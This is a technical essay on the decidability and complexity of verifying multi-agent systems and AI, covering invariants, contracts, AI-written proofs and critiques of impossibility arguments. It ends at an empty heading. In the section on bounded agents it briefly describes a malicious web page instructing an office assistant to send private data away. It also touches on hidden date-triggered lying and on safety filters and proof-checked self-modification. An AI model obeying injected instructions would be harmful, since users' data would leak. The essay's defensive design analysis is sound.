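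With private information, we can no longer evaluate one state at a time, because an agent must act the same way in all situations it can't tell apart. For a single agent, we can instead track the set of states consistent with its observations. A game with n states has at most 2ⁿ such sets, so the result is a larger but finite game with full information. These sets are not enough for two partners with different observations. Robot 1 has to consider what robot 2 thinks is possible, because that affects robot 2's action, and robot 2 has to reason about robot 1 in the same way. This reasoning can continue without end, and the agents' memories have no fixed limit.

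### Partners who check each other's record

Alur and colleagues stated that checking ATL is undecidable under private information and perfect recall, citing an unpublished result by Mihalis Yannakakis. Dima and Ţiplea published the first formal proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011). For any Turing machine, they construct a finite three-agent game in which agents 1 and 2 can avoid an error state forever if and only if the machine never halts on an empty tape.

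Agent 3 starts by sending signals alternately to agent 1 and agent 2, and it can stop at any time. Each of these two agents sees only its own signals. When agent 3 stops determines which part of the tape the run checks. Stopping after agent 1's seventh signal selects cell 7, while stopping after agent 2's seventh signal selects the boundary between cells 7 and 8. The game only has to store the contents of the selected cell or boundary, so it needs finitely many states however long the tape is.

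Suppose the machine's head moves right from cell 7 to cell 8.

- In the run about cell 7, agent 1 has to announce the move, or the game goes to the error state.
- Agent 1 has received seven signals in this run, but also in the run about the boundary. It can't distinguish the two, so it makes the same announcement there.
- In the boundary run, agent 2 has to repeat the announcement at the next step.
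- Agent 2 has received seven signals in the boundary run, but also in the run about cell 8. It therefore makes the announcement there too, and the game records that the head has arrived at cell 8.

The two agents swap roles when the machine moves left. Information thus passes from cell to cell across possible runs, only one of which actually takes place. Neither agent knows exactly which run it is in, so their only safe strategy is to work out the machine's entire computation correctly. If the machine halts, no correct announcement remains and the coalition fails. An algorithm that could check the formula in every such game would therefore solve the halting problem.

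In this game the strategies, not the system, have unlimited memory. Dima and Ţiplea point out that the strategies are easy to compute, and attribute the undecidability mainly to the agents' imperfect information.

### Constructing programs for separate processes

Pnueli and Rosner (1990), in *Distributed reactive systems are hard to synthesize*, had already found a similar obstacle in constructing programs. In *distributed synthesis*, we are given a specification and an architecture, which determines what information each process receives. The task is to find a finite-state program for each process so that together they satisfy the specification for all inputs from the environment. Each program is a strategy that depends on what its process observes, and the environment is the opponent. Pnueli and Rosner proved that no algorithm can determine in every case whether such programs exist.

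Two processes with separate inputs are enough to make the problem undecidable. In Finkbeiner and Schewe's version of the proof, in *Uniform Distributed Synthesis*, each process waits for a start signal and then has to write out the successive configurations of a Turing machine, symbol by symbol. The specification fixes the beginning and requires that if one process's current configuration is the successor of the other's, the same must be true of the next pair. The environment can start one process exactly one configuration later than the other. Neither process sees the other's start signal, so each must write every configuration correctly to be sure of meeting the specification. The problem remains undecidable even if the processes can read each other's output, because the specification can require them to encrypt that output with keys from the environment.

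The specification also requires both processes to reach the halting symbol, so suitable programs exist if and only if the machine halts. Searching through all programs in order of size will therefore find a solution if there is one, but no procedure can always confirm that there is none. In Dima and Ţiplea's game, by contrast, a coalition that is bound to fail does so within some fixed number of steps, and trying all strategies for that many steps will show this. No procedure can always confirm that the coalition can succeed.

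### Planning with a time limit

If the game lasts a limited number of steps, there are finitely many strategies, so the problem is decidable. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, by Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, determined its complexity for agents with a common goal. The environment behaves randomly, and each agent receives its own observations. The question is whether some joint plan achieves at least a given expected reward. The number of steps must be smaller than the number of states.

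The problem is P-complete for one agent that sees the whole state and PSPACE-complete for one agent with partial observations. For two or more agents with separate observations, it is complete for *NEXP*, the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in exponential time. P and NEXP are provably different, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for this last case, even if P = NP. Bernstein and colleagues expect that any algorithm for it needs doubly exponential time in the worst case.

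The proof again has two partners check each other. The problem is to cover a square grid with tiles when only certain types may be next to each other. For a grid of 1,024 by 1,024, the environment picks two squares at random in 40 steps, one binary digit at a time. Agent 1 learns the position of the first square and agent 2 that of the second, and each names a tile. They lose a point in any of these cases:

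- the squares are the same but the tiles differ;
- the squares are adjacent but the tiles don't fit together;
- the first square is the top left corner and agent 1 names the wrong tile for it.

Neither agent knows which square the other has, so they can avoid any expected loss only if both follow the same correct tiling of about a million squares. The game stays small because the environment only compares the digits as it produces them.

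With three or more agents, the problem is NEXP-complete even if their observations together always reveal the exact state, so the difficulty doesn't depend on the group as a whole lacking information. The proof adds a third agent that sees everything but can't act or communicate.

### Limiting memory

If agents have no memory, there are finitely many strategies even for games without a time limit, so ATL is decidable. An agent with 20 possible observations and three actions has 3²⁰ strategies, or about 3.5 billion. A fixed amount of memory can be treated as part of the agent's local state, but it makes the search much larger. With one bit of memory, the same agent has about 10³¹ strategies.

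If a coalition can force an outcome with limited memory, it can also do so with more, since it can ignore the extra memory. The reverse is not always true. The robots, for example, fail when they can't remember the lamp. *Distributed Synthesis for Parameterized Temporal Logics* (2017) describes *bounded synthesis*, a similar restriction that limits the search to programs of a fixed size and works for any architecture. We can raise the size step by step, but if no solution exists, we may never find that out this way.

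Even when agents use memoryless strategies, checking what they can achieve can require a lot of computation if the system has a short description. Such a description can define exponentially many states, and a memoryless strategy may need a separate entry for each. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, October 2026) determines how the complexity changes when the input is such a description instead of a list of states.

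| Type of claim | List of states | Short description |
|---|---|---|
| A coalition can force a result in one step | P | PSPACE |
| ATL | P with an NP solver | P with a NEXP solver |
| ATL* | PSPACE | P with a NEXP solver |
| Strategy logic | PSPACE | AEXP(poly) |

"P with a NEXP solver" is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time by an algorithm that can call a subroutine for NEXP problems. Strategy logic can also express statements such as "for every strategy of agent 1, agent 2 has a strategy that …". AEXP(poly) is the class of problems solvable in exponential time with polynomially many switches between "there is" and "for all". It lies between NEXP and EXPSPACE.

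The results for ATL and ATL* correct a 2015 paper by Huang, Chen and Su, which classified both as NEXP-complete. Checking a single claim that a coalition can force something is in NEXP, because one can guess an exponentially large strategy and check it. But ATL formulas can nest and negate such claims, so the answer to one may determine what to check next. The 2015 hardness proof used a formula about a single step, which can be checked in PSPACE.

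The one-step result depends on what it means to have a strategy. Suppose the crate is falling from chute A and two robots can't tell which chute it is. Going to A would work, but the robots don't know that. The table still counts them as having a strategy. A stricter definition requires the strategy to work also in every state that a member of the coalition considers possible. Under that definition, He and colleagues show that even one-step claims are as hard as ATL.

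### Ordering or sharing information

The problem can remain decidable for agents with unlimited memory if there are limits on who knows what. Finkbeiner and Schewe showed that distributed synthesis is decidable exactly when the architecture has no *information fork*. A fork exists when two processes each receive information from the environment that the other can't fully deduce. The two processes with separate inputs have a fork, but it disappears if one of them also receives the other's input. Fixing a process's program in advance can also remove a fork.

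Without a fork, we can order the processes by how much information they have. A better-informed process can work out what a less informed one will do because it has all the same information. The environment therefore can't exploit a lack of coordination between them. However, each additional level of information adds another exponential to the running time of Finkbeiner and Schewe's algorithm, so three levels take triply exponential time. *Symmetric Synthesis* (2017) proves that if all processes must run the same template, the problem is undecidable even for some architectures without a fork.

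The same kind of order makes games decidable. *Hierarchical Information and the Synthesis of Distributed Strategies* (2015) shows that the order may change during a run or temporarily fail to hold. *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) proves that ATL\* with perfect recall is decidable for all these games. This covers a supervisor that sees everything its subordinates see, but not two robots that always have separate cameras and cannot share the images.

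If all members of a coalition share their observations, they can act as a single agent, and the method of tracking sets of states works again. This requires reliable communication that reaches everyone before the next decision. That requirement excludes the situation Bernstein and colleagues had in mind, in which robots push a box together and lose time whenever they communicate.

Making all actions public helps for a different reason. Suppose every agent sees all actions, and these actions and the current state determine the next state. Then an agent can be uncertain only about where the game started, as when players receive hidden cards and then bet openly. Given the actions so far, each possible starting state leads to exactly one current state. There are finitely many pairs of starting and current states, so uncertainty can't grow without limit, and the problem is decidable even if the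 partners hold different cards. In the crate game, the dispatcher would have to announce the chute to both robots. The restriction excludes secret moves, private messages and chance events that only one agent observes.

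## Can a particular system be proved safe although no general procedure exists?

No algorithm can judge every system correctly, but a proof about one system can be short, like Lamport's argument about the buffer. Most safety proofs use an inductive invariant, which is a condition that is true initially and that every step preserves. Such a condition always holds, so if it implies the safety property, the system is safe.

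### One equation for any number of agents

In the lock system, an agent takes one free lock when it becomes critical and returns it when it leaves, so the sum of free locks and critical agents never changes. With one lock, we therefore always have

free locks + critical agents = 1

The number of free locks can't be negative, so there is never more than one critical agent. The backward search proved the same thing for every number of agents, but anyone can check this proof in seconds. It also extends to any number of locks. With L locks the sum is always L, so at most L agents can be critical at once. The proof uses only the initial state and the two types of step, so it doesn't require examining runs.

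A true safety property is often not inductive by itself. In the one-lock system, the property "at most one agent is critical" always holds. It also holds in the state with one free lock, five idle agents and one critical agent, but from there a second agent can become critical, which violates the property. The system never reaches that state, but a check of single steps cannot rule it out. We have to strengthen the property with a condition that excludes the state, such as the equation.

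*Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a less obvious example. In *two-phase commit*, several nodes must either all carry out a transaction or all abort it. Each node votes yes or no, and a coordinator sends a commit signal if all nodes voted yes or an abort signal if any node voted no or failed. A flag records that a node has voted no or failed. Part of the safety property is that no node aborts unless this flag is set.

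This is true but not inductive. Suppose an abort signal has gone out and the flag is not set. No node has aborted yet, so the property holds, but a node that obeys the signal will violate it. We can exclude this state with a new condition:

- If there is an abort signal, the flag is set.

The new condition has the same weakness. The coordinator could break it from a state in which a node has voted no and the flag is not set. So we need one more:

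- If any node has voted no or failed, the flag is set.

Voting no and failing both set the flag in the same step, so nothing can break this last condition. Together, the three statements are inductive for any number of nodes.

### How provers find the missing conditions

Checking a proposed invariant is usually much easier than finding one, which often takes experts weeks or months, according to Cao and colleagues. No method can find and confirm an invariant for every safe system, because such a method would contradict the undecidability theorems.

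The backward search from the bad states finds invariants when it stops, because no step leads from a state outside its final thresholds to a state inside them. A method called *IC3* avoids computing all the dangerous states and deals with one at a time. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Look for a state that satisfies all the conditions so far but can violate one of them in a single step. In the one-lock system, this could be a state with one free lock, one idle agent and one critical agent.
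2. Trace the state backwards. If the trail leads to an initial state, the system has a real fault.
3. Otherwise, add a condition that excludes the state and preferably many similar ones, such as "no lock is free while an agent is critical".
4. Repeat until no such state is left.

In the example, the next dangerous state has two free locks and one idle agent. If that agent entered its critical section, one lock would still be free while an agent was critical. Adding the condition "at most one lock is free" excludes this state, and the conditions are then inductive.

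The third step requires insight when the conditions concern sets of nodes and messages. Cao and colleagues have a language model propose conditions, and the rest of the program tests each proposal and discards the wrong ones. With Claude Opus 4.6, this combination found invariants for all 29 protocols in their test. The same model succeeded on 23 when it had to write each invariant in one go, and the best earlier tool succeeded on 26. With a weaker model, the combination succeeded on 27.

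The comparison on two-phase commit shows why the division of labour helps. On its own, the model made 44 attempts in ten minutes and failed. Most of its conditions were correct, but it kept including false ones, for example that the coordinator sends an abort signal only if some node did not vote yes. This is false because a node can vote yes and then crash. A failed check of the whole list doesn't show which condition caused the failure. With IC3, the model had to answer only two requests, and the program finished in 171 seconds.

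The search covers only a small fixed number of nodes, so AI agents wrote proofs, with little human help, that the conditions are inductive for any number of nodes. A proof checker accepted the proofs for all 29 protocols. One of these is an industrial protocol for changing the membership of a group of database servers, which none of the four earlier tools could handle.

*Abduction of trap invariants in parameterized systems* (Esparza, Raskin and Welzel, 2021) also starts from small systems. One of its examples is a simplified version of Dijkstra's mutual exclusion algorithm. An agent that wants to enter the critical section raises a flag, checks the other agents' flags one after another, and enters only if it finds them all down. In a group of seven, at least one of agents 3 and 5 always has its flag down or has not yet successfully checked the other's flag. This condition is inductive because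 an agent can complete its check of the other only if the other's flag is down. It also rules out both agents being in the critical section at once, since both flags would then be up and both checks complete.

This condition does not involve the other five agents, so the method generalises it to any two agents in a group of any size. The method must then prove that the generalised conditions guarantee safety for every group size. Whether they do is undecidable in general when agents inspect one another one at a time, but automatic theorem provers settled the question for several standard mutual exclusion algorithms.

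### Contracts between agents

In *assume-guarantee reasoning*, we verify each agent separately against a *contract*, which states what the agent guarantees if the other agents behave as assumed. If the guarantees cover all the assumptions, the whole system satisfies the guarantees, and we don't have to search its global states. Each check involves only one agent's local states and what its contract includes about the other agents. If all agents run the same template, one check may be enough for any number of them.

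In Lamport's buffer argument, the producer assumes that no other process adds messages, and the consumer guarantees that it never adds any. The consumer's guarantee depends on nothing else, so it can be proved first and then used in the proof about the producer.

Contracts can also depend on each other in a circle. In the lock system, each agent can assume that the equation holds when its turn comes and guarantee that it still holds afterwards, so every agent relies on all the others. The argument is still valid because the equation is true at the start and each agent keeps its guarantee for at least one step longer than the others have kept theirs. No agent can therefore be the first to break the equation.

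Circular contracts fail when that extra step is missing:

- **Liveness.** Two agents each promise to send a message eventually if the other one does. If both wait for the other to begin, both keep their contracts and no message is ever sent. There is no step at which anyone first breaks a promise. To repair this, one agent has to promise to send without waiting.
- **Simultaneous choices.** Two agents choose a number at the same moment, and each promises to choose 0 if the other does. Both can choose 1, and neither has broken its contract.

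A contract is also useless without a reason to believe that the agent will satisfy it. A proof can provide that reason for an ordinary program. If nobody can analyse the agent, as with a large language model, something outside it has to enforce the contract.

### Designing a system so that a proof exists

A designer can choose which system to build, and many of the restrictions that made verification decidable in earlier sections are under the designer's control, such as making all actions public or never letting an agent test whether a local state is empty.

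Another option is to put everything that matters for safety into one small component. Suppose a separate program hands out the lock, and agents can't use the resource without the lock. The proof of the equation then concerns only that program. Even if the agents are language models or malicious, at most one will have access at a time. This design doesn't guarantee liveness, because an agent might never return the lock.

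In the thesis *Systematic Design and Formal Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, Pilotto (2011) applies the idea to communication. A team of robots has to form a pattern while messages may be lost, delayed or delivered in the wrong order. Pilotto gives conditions on the robots' rules under which a proof for a simpler system, where robots read one another's states directly, still holds when messages are unreliable. A designer who meets these conditions does not have to analyse all these delivery faults. For systems where some messages may be forged, Pilotto derives a limit on the robots' lasting error instead of proving that the error disappears.

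The language in which engineers describe a system also matters. Lean's *Veil* describes a tool for verifying distributed protocols and notes that an SMT solver may fail without a useful explanation when the formulas go beyond what it can decide. Some restricted kinds of formula are always decidable, and Sergey, who presents the same tool, notes that they are expressive enough for complex protocols. Veil therefore includes ready-made descriptions of common design patterns that use only these kinds of formula.

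Similarly, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, propose building AI systems from many agents, each with deliberate limits on its memory, computing power, tools and access to data, instead of making one agent ever more capable. For example, no single office assistant should have access to private data, untrusted web pages and outside communication at once, because a malicious page could instruct it to send the data away. Each agent's interface would specify what it accepts and returns, which tools it may call and how others can verify its output. Hyland and colleagues accept that such systems get less general capability out of the same computing power, and don't claim that they are always preferable.

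This position paper contains no theorems. How much a limit helps with verification depends on what it limits. Software outside the agents can enforce permissions. We can draw a network showing what each agent may read and whom it may message, then look for a path from the private data to the outside world. If there is none, the data can't leak through these channels, whatever the agents do. The search is fast even for a million agents. It has to cover the whole network, because an agent that may read private data but not send emails can pass the data to another agent that may send them. The check ignores what messages contain, so it will reject some harmless designs.

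A limit on capability, such as being bad at manipulating people, is much harder to use in a proof. Nobody has a formula for it, and exact verification methods for neural networks don't scale to models of the relevant size. The agent that assigns the work is also a risk. Hyland and colleagues warn that a coordinator with unrestricted access would recreate the single powerful agent at a higher level.

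### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, the main obstacle to proving real software correct was the labour of writing proofs by hand. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software to this labour. It instead gives whole statements to Claude Code, an ordinary programming tool not specialised for proofs, which writes complete proofs for the proof checker Coq. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a 7,800-line proof of a compiler's correctness that took about 96 hours with AI, whereas a comparable proof had taken the same researcher several months by hand. *Lean* (2026), a talk by de Moura, the creator of the proof checker of that name, describes how a general-purpose AI translated the compression library zlib into Lean and proved the result correct for every possible input.

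The largest effort so far is described in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), which reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs build on existing fuzz tests, which run a library on many generated inputs to find crashes. Claude proved that no input under 64 megabytes can make such a test crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs also exclude memory errors and failed assertions. Testing could not have covered all the inputs of that size, because there are more than 10¹⁵⁰ ᵐⁱˡˡⁱᵒⁿ of them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proofs at about 180 million lines and reports hundreds of bugs that the original tests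 had missed.

This doesn't conflict with undecidability, because the AI can fail on some programs. It also doesn't matter much that language models make mistakes. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the AI has to try again. The checker only has to confirm that each step of a given proof follows from earlier ones, which is decidable.

The checker can contain errors, and AI agents have become good at finding them. After two rounds of such discoveries in August 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced four additional checkers for Lean. Claude wrote one of them, under close human supervision, and proved that it never accepts a contradictory set of statements. That proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and compiler errors could still affect the running program. An AI therefore translated the checker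 into a second programming language, with a proof that the translation follows the same algorithm. The compilers for the two languages are unlikely to share the same error.

AI has made much less difference to deciding what to prove. A library that returns the wrong answer to every request may never crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules of how software should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A proof that the software never crashes would miss them too. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel conforms to a published standard, but this was possible because somebody had already written the standard. No such document exists for most of what people want from a group of agents. When an AI writes the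 formal statement as well as the proof, someone still has to check that the statement means what it should. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends several tests before relying on AI-written Lean code.

A proof also applies only to its model of the environment. The guarantees for the 123 libraries hold for a model of a particular type of processor running Linux. In the two-phase commit protocol of Cao and colleagues, nodes that crash never recover, so the proof doesn't cover a node that restarts and votes again. The proof also doesn't cover the code that implements the protocol, where a programmer can still make mistakes.

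### From "no algorithm" to "no proof"

Several authors argue that it is mathematically impossible to verify the safety of advanced AI. Many of these arguments start from the fact that no algorithm can judge all programs, but a conclusion about a particular AI system requires a further step.

For any fixed set of axioms that proves only true statements, some safe systems have no proof of safety. Otherwise, a search through all proofs would confirm every safe system and no unsafe one, which is impossible. One such system is a program that looks for a contradiction in the axioms and raises an alarm if it finds one. It never raises the alarm, but by Gödel's incompleteness theorem the axioms can't prove this. However, the theorem doesn't show that the same is true of any system engineers want to build. Engineers can also change a design they can't prove safe, whereas a general verifier has to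 judge every possible program as written.

### Arguments from finite evidence

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher, doesn't rely on undecidability at all. In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, he starts from three premises:

- A language model can face an unlimited variety of situations.
- Researchers can only ever observe it in a small number of them.
- Infinitely many good and bad rules of behaviour fit the same observations.

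For example, "tell the truth" and "tell the truth until a certain date, then lie" are indistinguishable before that date. Arvan concludes that nobody can establish that a model is safe until it is too late.

The argument is a sound warning about tests, but it doesn't rule out proofs, because a proof can use the program as well as its behaviour. The program for the second rule has to check the date or something that depends on it, and the program for the first doesn't. The network that controlled the robot following another one had infinitely many possible inputs, but three cases covered them all. Arvan extends his conclusion to research on the inner workings of models because, he argues, its evidence also comes from few situations. But a model's parameters determine its output in every situation. There are too many parameters for present methods to analyse, which is a practical limit rather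 than a logical one.

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, combines results from complexity theory with a similar premise, that a verifier running in polynomial time can query only finitely many inputs. Verification is NP-hard for ReLU networks and undecidable for architectures that can simulate any Turing machine. Agarwal acknowledges that language models with a fixed context window and finite precision cannot do this, so only the NP-hardness result applies to them. Agarwal concludes that no verifier can be all three of sound, complete and fast.

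Agarwal illustrates the premise about queries with a classifier that outputs 1 for every number x above a threshold θ. The classifier counts as safe if θ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between these values, so a verifier that tries none of those inputs can't distinguish the two classifiers. But a verifier that can read the program only has to compare θ with 0.05.

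Agarwal's own experiment goes against the premise too. It applies bound propagation to a small network with two inputs and 32 hidden units. The method certified 49 per cent of the region of interest, an area containing infinitely many inputs. It was inconclusive for areas of 64 per cent and above because the ranges it computed were too wide, not because it had tried too few inputs. An exact method could do better, since 32 units divide the input plane into at most 529 regions, and checking each one takes only a small linear program.

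If P differs from NP, the NP-hardness result still rules out a polynomial-time verifier that certifies every safe network, but a developer needs a certificate for only one. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) also relies partly on worst-case complexity, and concludes that no AI system could ever qualify as safety-critical in the engineering sense. But Akintunde and colleagues proved that the aircraft in their example stay apart for six steps, even though the verification problem for the aircraft advisory networks was coNP-complete.

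### Building from verified parts

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, and concludes that engineers shouldn't build arbitrary ones. If they start with a finite set of components proven to be aligned and combine them only in ways that preserve alignment, they can construct infinitely many provably aligned systems.

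Their main example is a filter like the one that replaces a robot's forbidden actions with idling. The filter uses a *judge* function to decide which of a model's outputs to replace, and it substitutes an output that the judge is known to approve. This works for any model under three conditions. The model must always stop, so that there is an output to judge. Somebody must be able to write the judge function. Every input must have an acceptable substitute output, which is easy for a robot that can stand still but not for an aircraft.

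A neural network that runs once always stops, but a language model that acts in a loop may run forever. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the number of steps, after which the system enters a final state that it can't leave. They add that this limit makes safety decidable but does not guarantee that the system is safe.

The construction refutes the claim that provably safe AI is impossible. How much it achieves depends on the judge, and with several agents, judging each output separately is not enough. Either of two trains can safely enter an empty tunnel alone, but they crash if both enter. The judge would have to examine joint actions, or the trains would need contracts. Judging outputs separately also fails when a series of outputs is dangerous together but each one is harmless. If every component halts, running them one after another also halts, but a sequence of safe components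 is often unsafe.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that restricting AI to finite machines that halt doesn't help. One can check a single finite machine, but no algorithm can decide whether a property holds across all finite hardware configurations. This is correct and closely related to the undecidability of parameterized systems. But the lock equation is a proof about infinitely many finite systems, and the absence of a general algorithm didn't prevent it.

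The reply also considers systems that modify themselves. A safety certificate for one version is of little use once the system replaces that version. Gumbau Mezquita considers a rule that turns any program into a successor whose behaviour depends only on the current program's behaviour. If the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, and a program that never answers is unsafe and stays so, then no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether its successor has the same status, safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of having a successor with the same status. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

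The theorem is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. In the paper's example, a program is safe if it answers every request, and its successors answer at most request 0. Every successor is therefore unsafe, so once we know that the current version is safe, it is trivial to predict that the next one won't be. However, no algorithm can determine whether the current version is safe.

Other rules do cause the difficulty Gumbau Mezquita has in mind. Suppose that, before answering request number y, the successor runs the current version on requests 0 to y. If all the answers are the same number k, the successor answers k + 1. Otherwise it never answers. Even if we know that the current version answers every request, the successor does so only if the current version gives the same answer to every request, and no algorithm can determine this for every program.

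Suppose instead that the system starts with a program that always answers 0. Its successor always answers 1, the next version always answers 2, and so on. The behaviour changes with every version, but every version answers every request. "The current version gives the same answer to every request" is an inductive invariant, with the induction running over versions instead of steps.

The same kind of argument works for a much more useful design. The system may propose any successor, but a fixed checker installs it only if it comes with a valid proof that it meets the specification. If the first version has such a proof, so does every later one. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem doesn't apply when the rule of self-modification is restricted. He also discusses this design, and objects that the system has to pause while the checker works and that it loses safe improvements whose proofs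 are too long. These are real drawbacks, but neither makes a lasting guarantee impossible. The guarantee does require that the system can't alter the checker or the specification.

He also argues that delegating the task to a supervisor doesn't help, because a supervisor that can verify a general AI would have to be equally general and so would need a supervisor of its own. That would be true if the supervisor had to work out by itself what the system will do. With a proof checker, the system or another AI finds the proof, and the checker can be a small program that never changes. The chain of supervisors then ends with what the checker depends on, such as its axioms, its compiler and the computer it runs on.

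Proving a current language model safe runs into two problems before the lack of a general procedure matters. No formula defines safe behaviour in general, and exact verification methods work only on much smaller neural networks. A checker that required a proof of safe behaviour would have to reject practically every new language model, including the safe ones.

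## If every rule is known, can the outcome be computed without running the system?

A safety proof rules out certain outcomes but doesn't show which of the others will happen. If the agents follow deterministic rules and we know their starting states, we can find out by running the system one step at a time, though sometimes there is a much faster way.

Buss and colleagues turned this into a precise problem. The input consists of n identical agents with their starting states, the template they all follow, and a number of steps T. The system counts as predictable if an algorithm can compute the global state after T steps in time polynomial in n, the number of local states and the logarithm of T. The logarithm is roughly the number of digits in T, so simulating all T steps takes too long to qualify. If T is 10³⁰, which has 31 digits, the algorithm might take a few thousand or a few million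 operations, while running the system at a billion steps per second would take about 32 trillion years.

Every finite deterministic system eventually repeats a global state, but this alone doesn't provide a shortcut for computing the outcome. With n agents that each have m local states, the first repeat may take up to mⁿ steps.

### One signal for all agents

In the model of Buss and colleagues, all agents move simultaneously. At each step, they receive the same signal, 0 or 1, and each agent's next local state depends only on this signal and its current local state. A *control rule* computes the signal from the number of agents in each local state. It can add and compare these numbers and use the phrases "for every state" and "there is a state". One of the paper's examples is a factory where a supervisor briefly cuts the power to all machines whenever any of them enters a special state.

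The control rule determines how hard prediction is:

- If the rule doesn't refer to any particular state, prediction takes polynomial time. An example is "some state contains three or more agents".
- Otherwise, prediction is PSPACE-complete, or as hard as any problem that an algorithm can solve with polynomial memory. An example is "no agent is in state A".

A rule is of the easy type if swapping the numbers of agents between states never changes whether it is true, even if its wording names a particular state. For example, "Every state contains as many agents as state A" names A, but it is true exactly when all states contain equally many agents, so it is of the easy type.

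Buss and colleagues also imagine a government that bases decisions on opinion polls, with moods such as "happy" or "subversive" as the local states. If nothing is known about how people's moods change, only policies that treat all moods alike are sure to have predictable effects.

### Agents that meet never separate

In the easy type, two agents in the same local state receive the same signal and so make the same move, which means that once they meet, they stay together. The proof therefore treats all agents in one state as a group. Groups can merge but never split, so with m local states there are at most m − 1 mergers.

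The control rule can't distinguish one state from another, so the signal depends only on the sizes of the groups and stays constant between mergers. While the signal is constant, each local state always leads to the same next one, so every group is in a loop after at most m steps. If no groups have merged by then, they never will, because separate groups that are already in loops can't meet. Each agent then repeats its movements with a period of at most m, and we can find its state at any later time by simple division. We have to simulate at most m steps for each merger and m steps after the last one, which is at most m² steps in total.

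In an example from the paper, four agents have the local states A, B, C and D. The signal is 1 if every state contains an agent or some state contains at least three, and 0 otherwise. The agents then move as follows:

| Signal | From A | From B | From C | From D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | to B | to C | to D | to B |
| 0 | to D | to A | to D | to C |

If the agents start in four different states, the run begins like this:

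| Step | Agents 1 to 4 | Group sizes | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B, C, D | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | B, C, D, B | 2, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 2 | A, D, C, A | 2, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 3 | D, C, D, D | 3, 1 | 1 |
| 4 | B, D, B, B | 3, 1 | 1 |
| 5 | C, B, C, C | 3, 1 | 1 |
| 6 | D, C, D, D | 3, 1 | 1 |

Agents 1 and 4 merge at step 1, and agent 3 joins them at step 3. The state at step 6 is the same as at step 3, so the system repeats every three steps from step 3 on. Dividing 10¹⁰⁰ by 3 leaves a remainder of 1, as does dividing 4 by 3, so the state after 10¹⁰⁰ steps is the same as at step 4, with agent 2 in D and the others in B.

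### A computer made of group sizes

If the rule refers to a particular state, the signal can change whenever a group enters or leaves that state, even if no groups ever merge. Buss and colleagues use this to simulate a Turing machine with a limited, circular tape and a head that moves one cell to the right at every step.

Apart from a few states whose agents never move, every local state in the construction contains one of two numbers of agents, n₁ or n₂. A group of n₁ agents acts as a token. The numbers are chosen so that the signal is 1 exactly when there is a token in one special state, which we can call zero. Each cell of the tape, except the one under the head, has a token whose position records three things: the cell's symbol, its distance from the head, and the number of the entry in the machine's table of rules that applies at present. One more token acts as a timer. The simulation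 repeats two stages:

1. While the signal is 0, the timer counts down towards zero. At each step, every token on the tape also moves on to the next entry number, returning to the first after the last.
2. When the timer reaches zero, the signal is 1 for one step. All cells on the tape move one place closer to the head, and the token for the cell that the head now reaches becomes the new timer. Its starting value depends on the cell's symbol and the old entry number.

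The construction sets this starting value so that when the timer runs out, all tokens on the tape have reached the entry that applies next. Every agent therefore receives the choice of entry through the time between two signals, although each signal is only a 0 or a 1. During the same countdown, the old timer becomes the token for the symbol the machine has just written. For a machine with two symbols and five control states, each machine step takes at most 4,410 agent steps.

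Predicting the agents far enough ahead thus reveals whether the machine halts, which is a PSPACE-complete problem when the tape is limited. Prediction is no harder than this problem, because we can run the system while storing only the current global state and a step counter. If P differs from PSPACE, which nobody has proved, no polynomial-time shortcut works for every such system.

For every rule that depends on a particular state, some templates make prediction hard, but others may make it easy. Prediction can be hard only if the numbers of agents and local states are both large. If either number is at most ten, for example, prediction takes polynomial time under any rule. With at most ten local states, the next set of group sizes depends only on the current one, and the number of possible sets grows only polynomially with the number of agents.

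Buss and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always determine which type a rule belongs to. Suppose S is a statement about group sizes that doesn't refer to any particular state, and consider the rule "S is true and A contains more agents than B". If S is never true when the group sizes differ, the rule is always false, so it belongs to the easy type. If S is true for some unequal sizes, assigning a larger group to A and a smaller one to B makes the rule true, and swapping them makes it false, so the rule belongs to the hard type. But S can express that a given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, and no algorithm can decide this for every equation. In practice, many rules are easy to classify. For instance, a rule that contains no state names is always of the easy type.

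### Computational irreducibility

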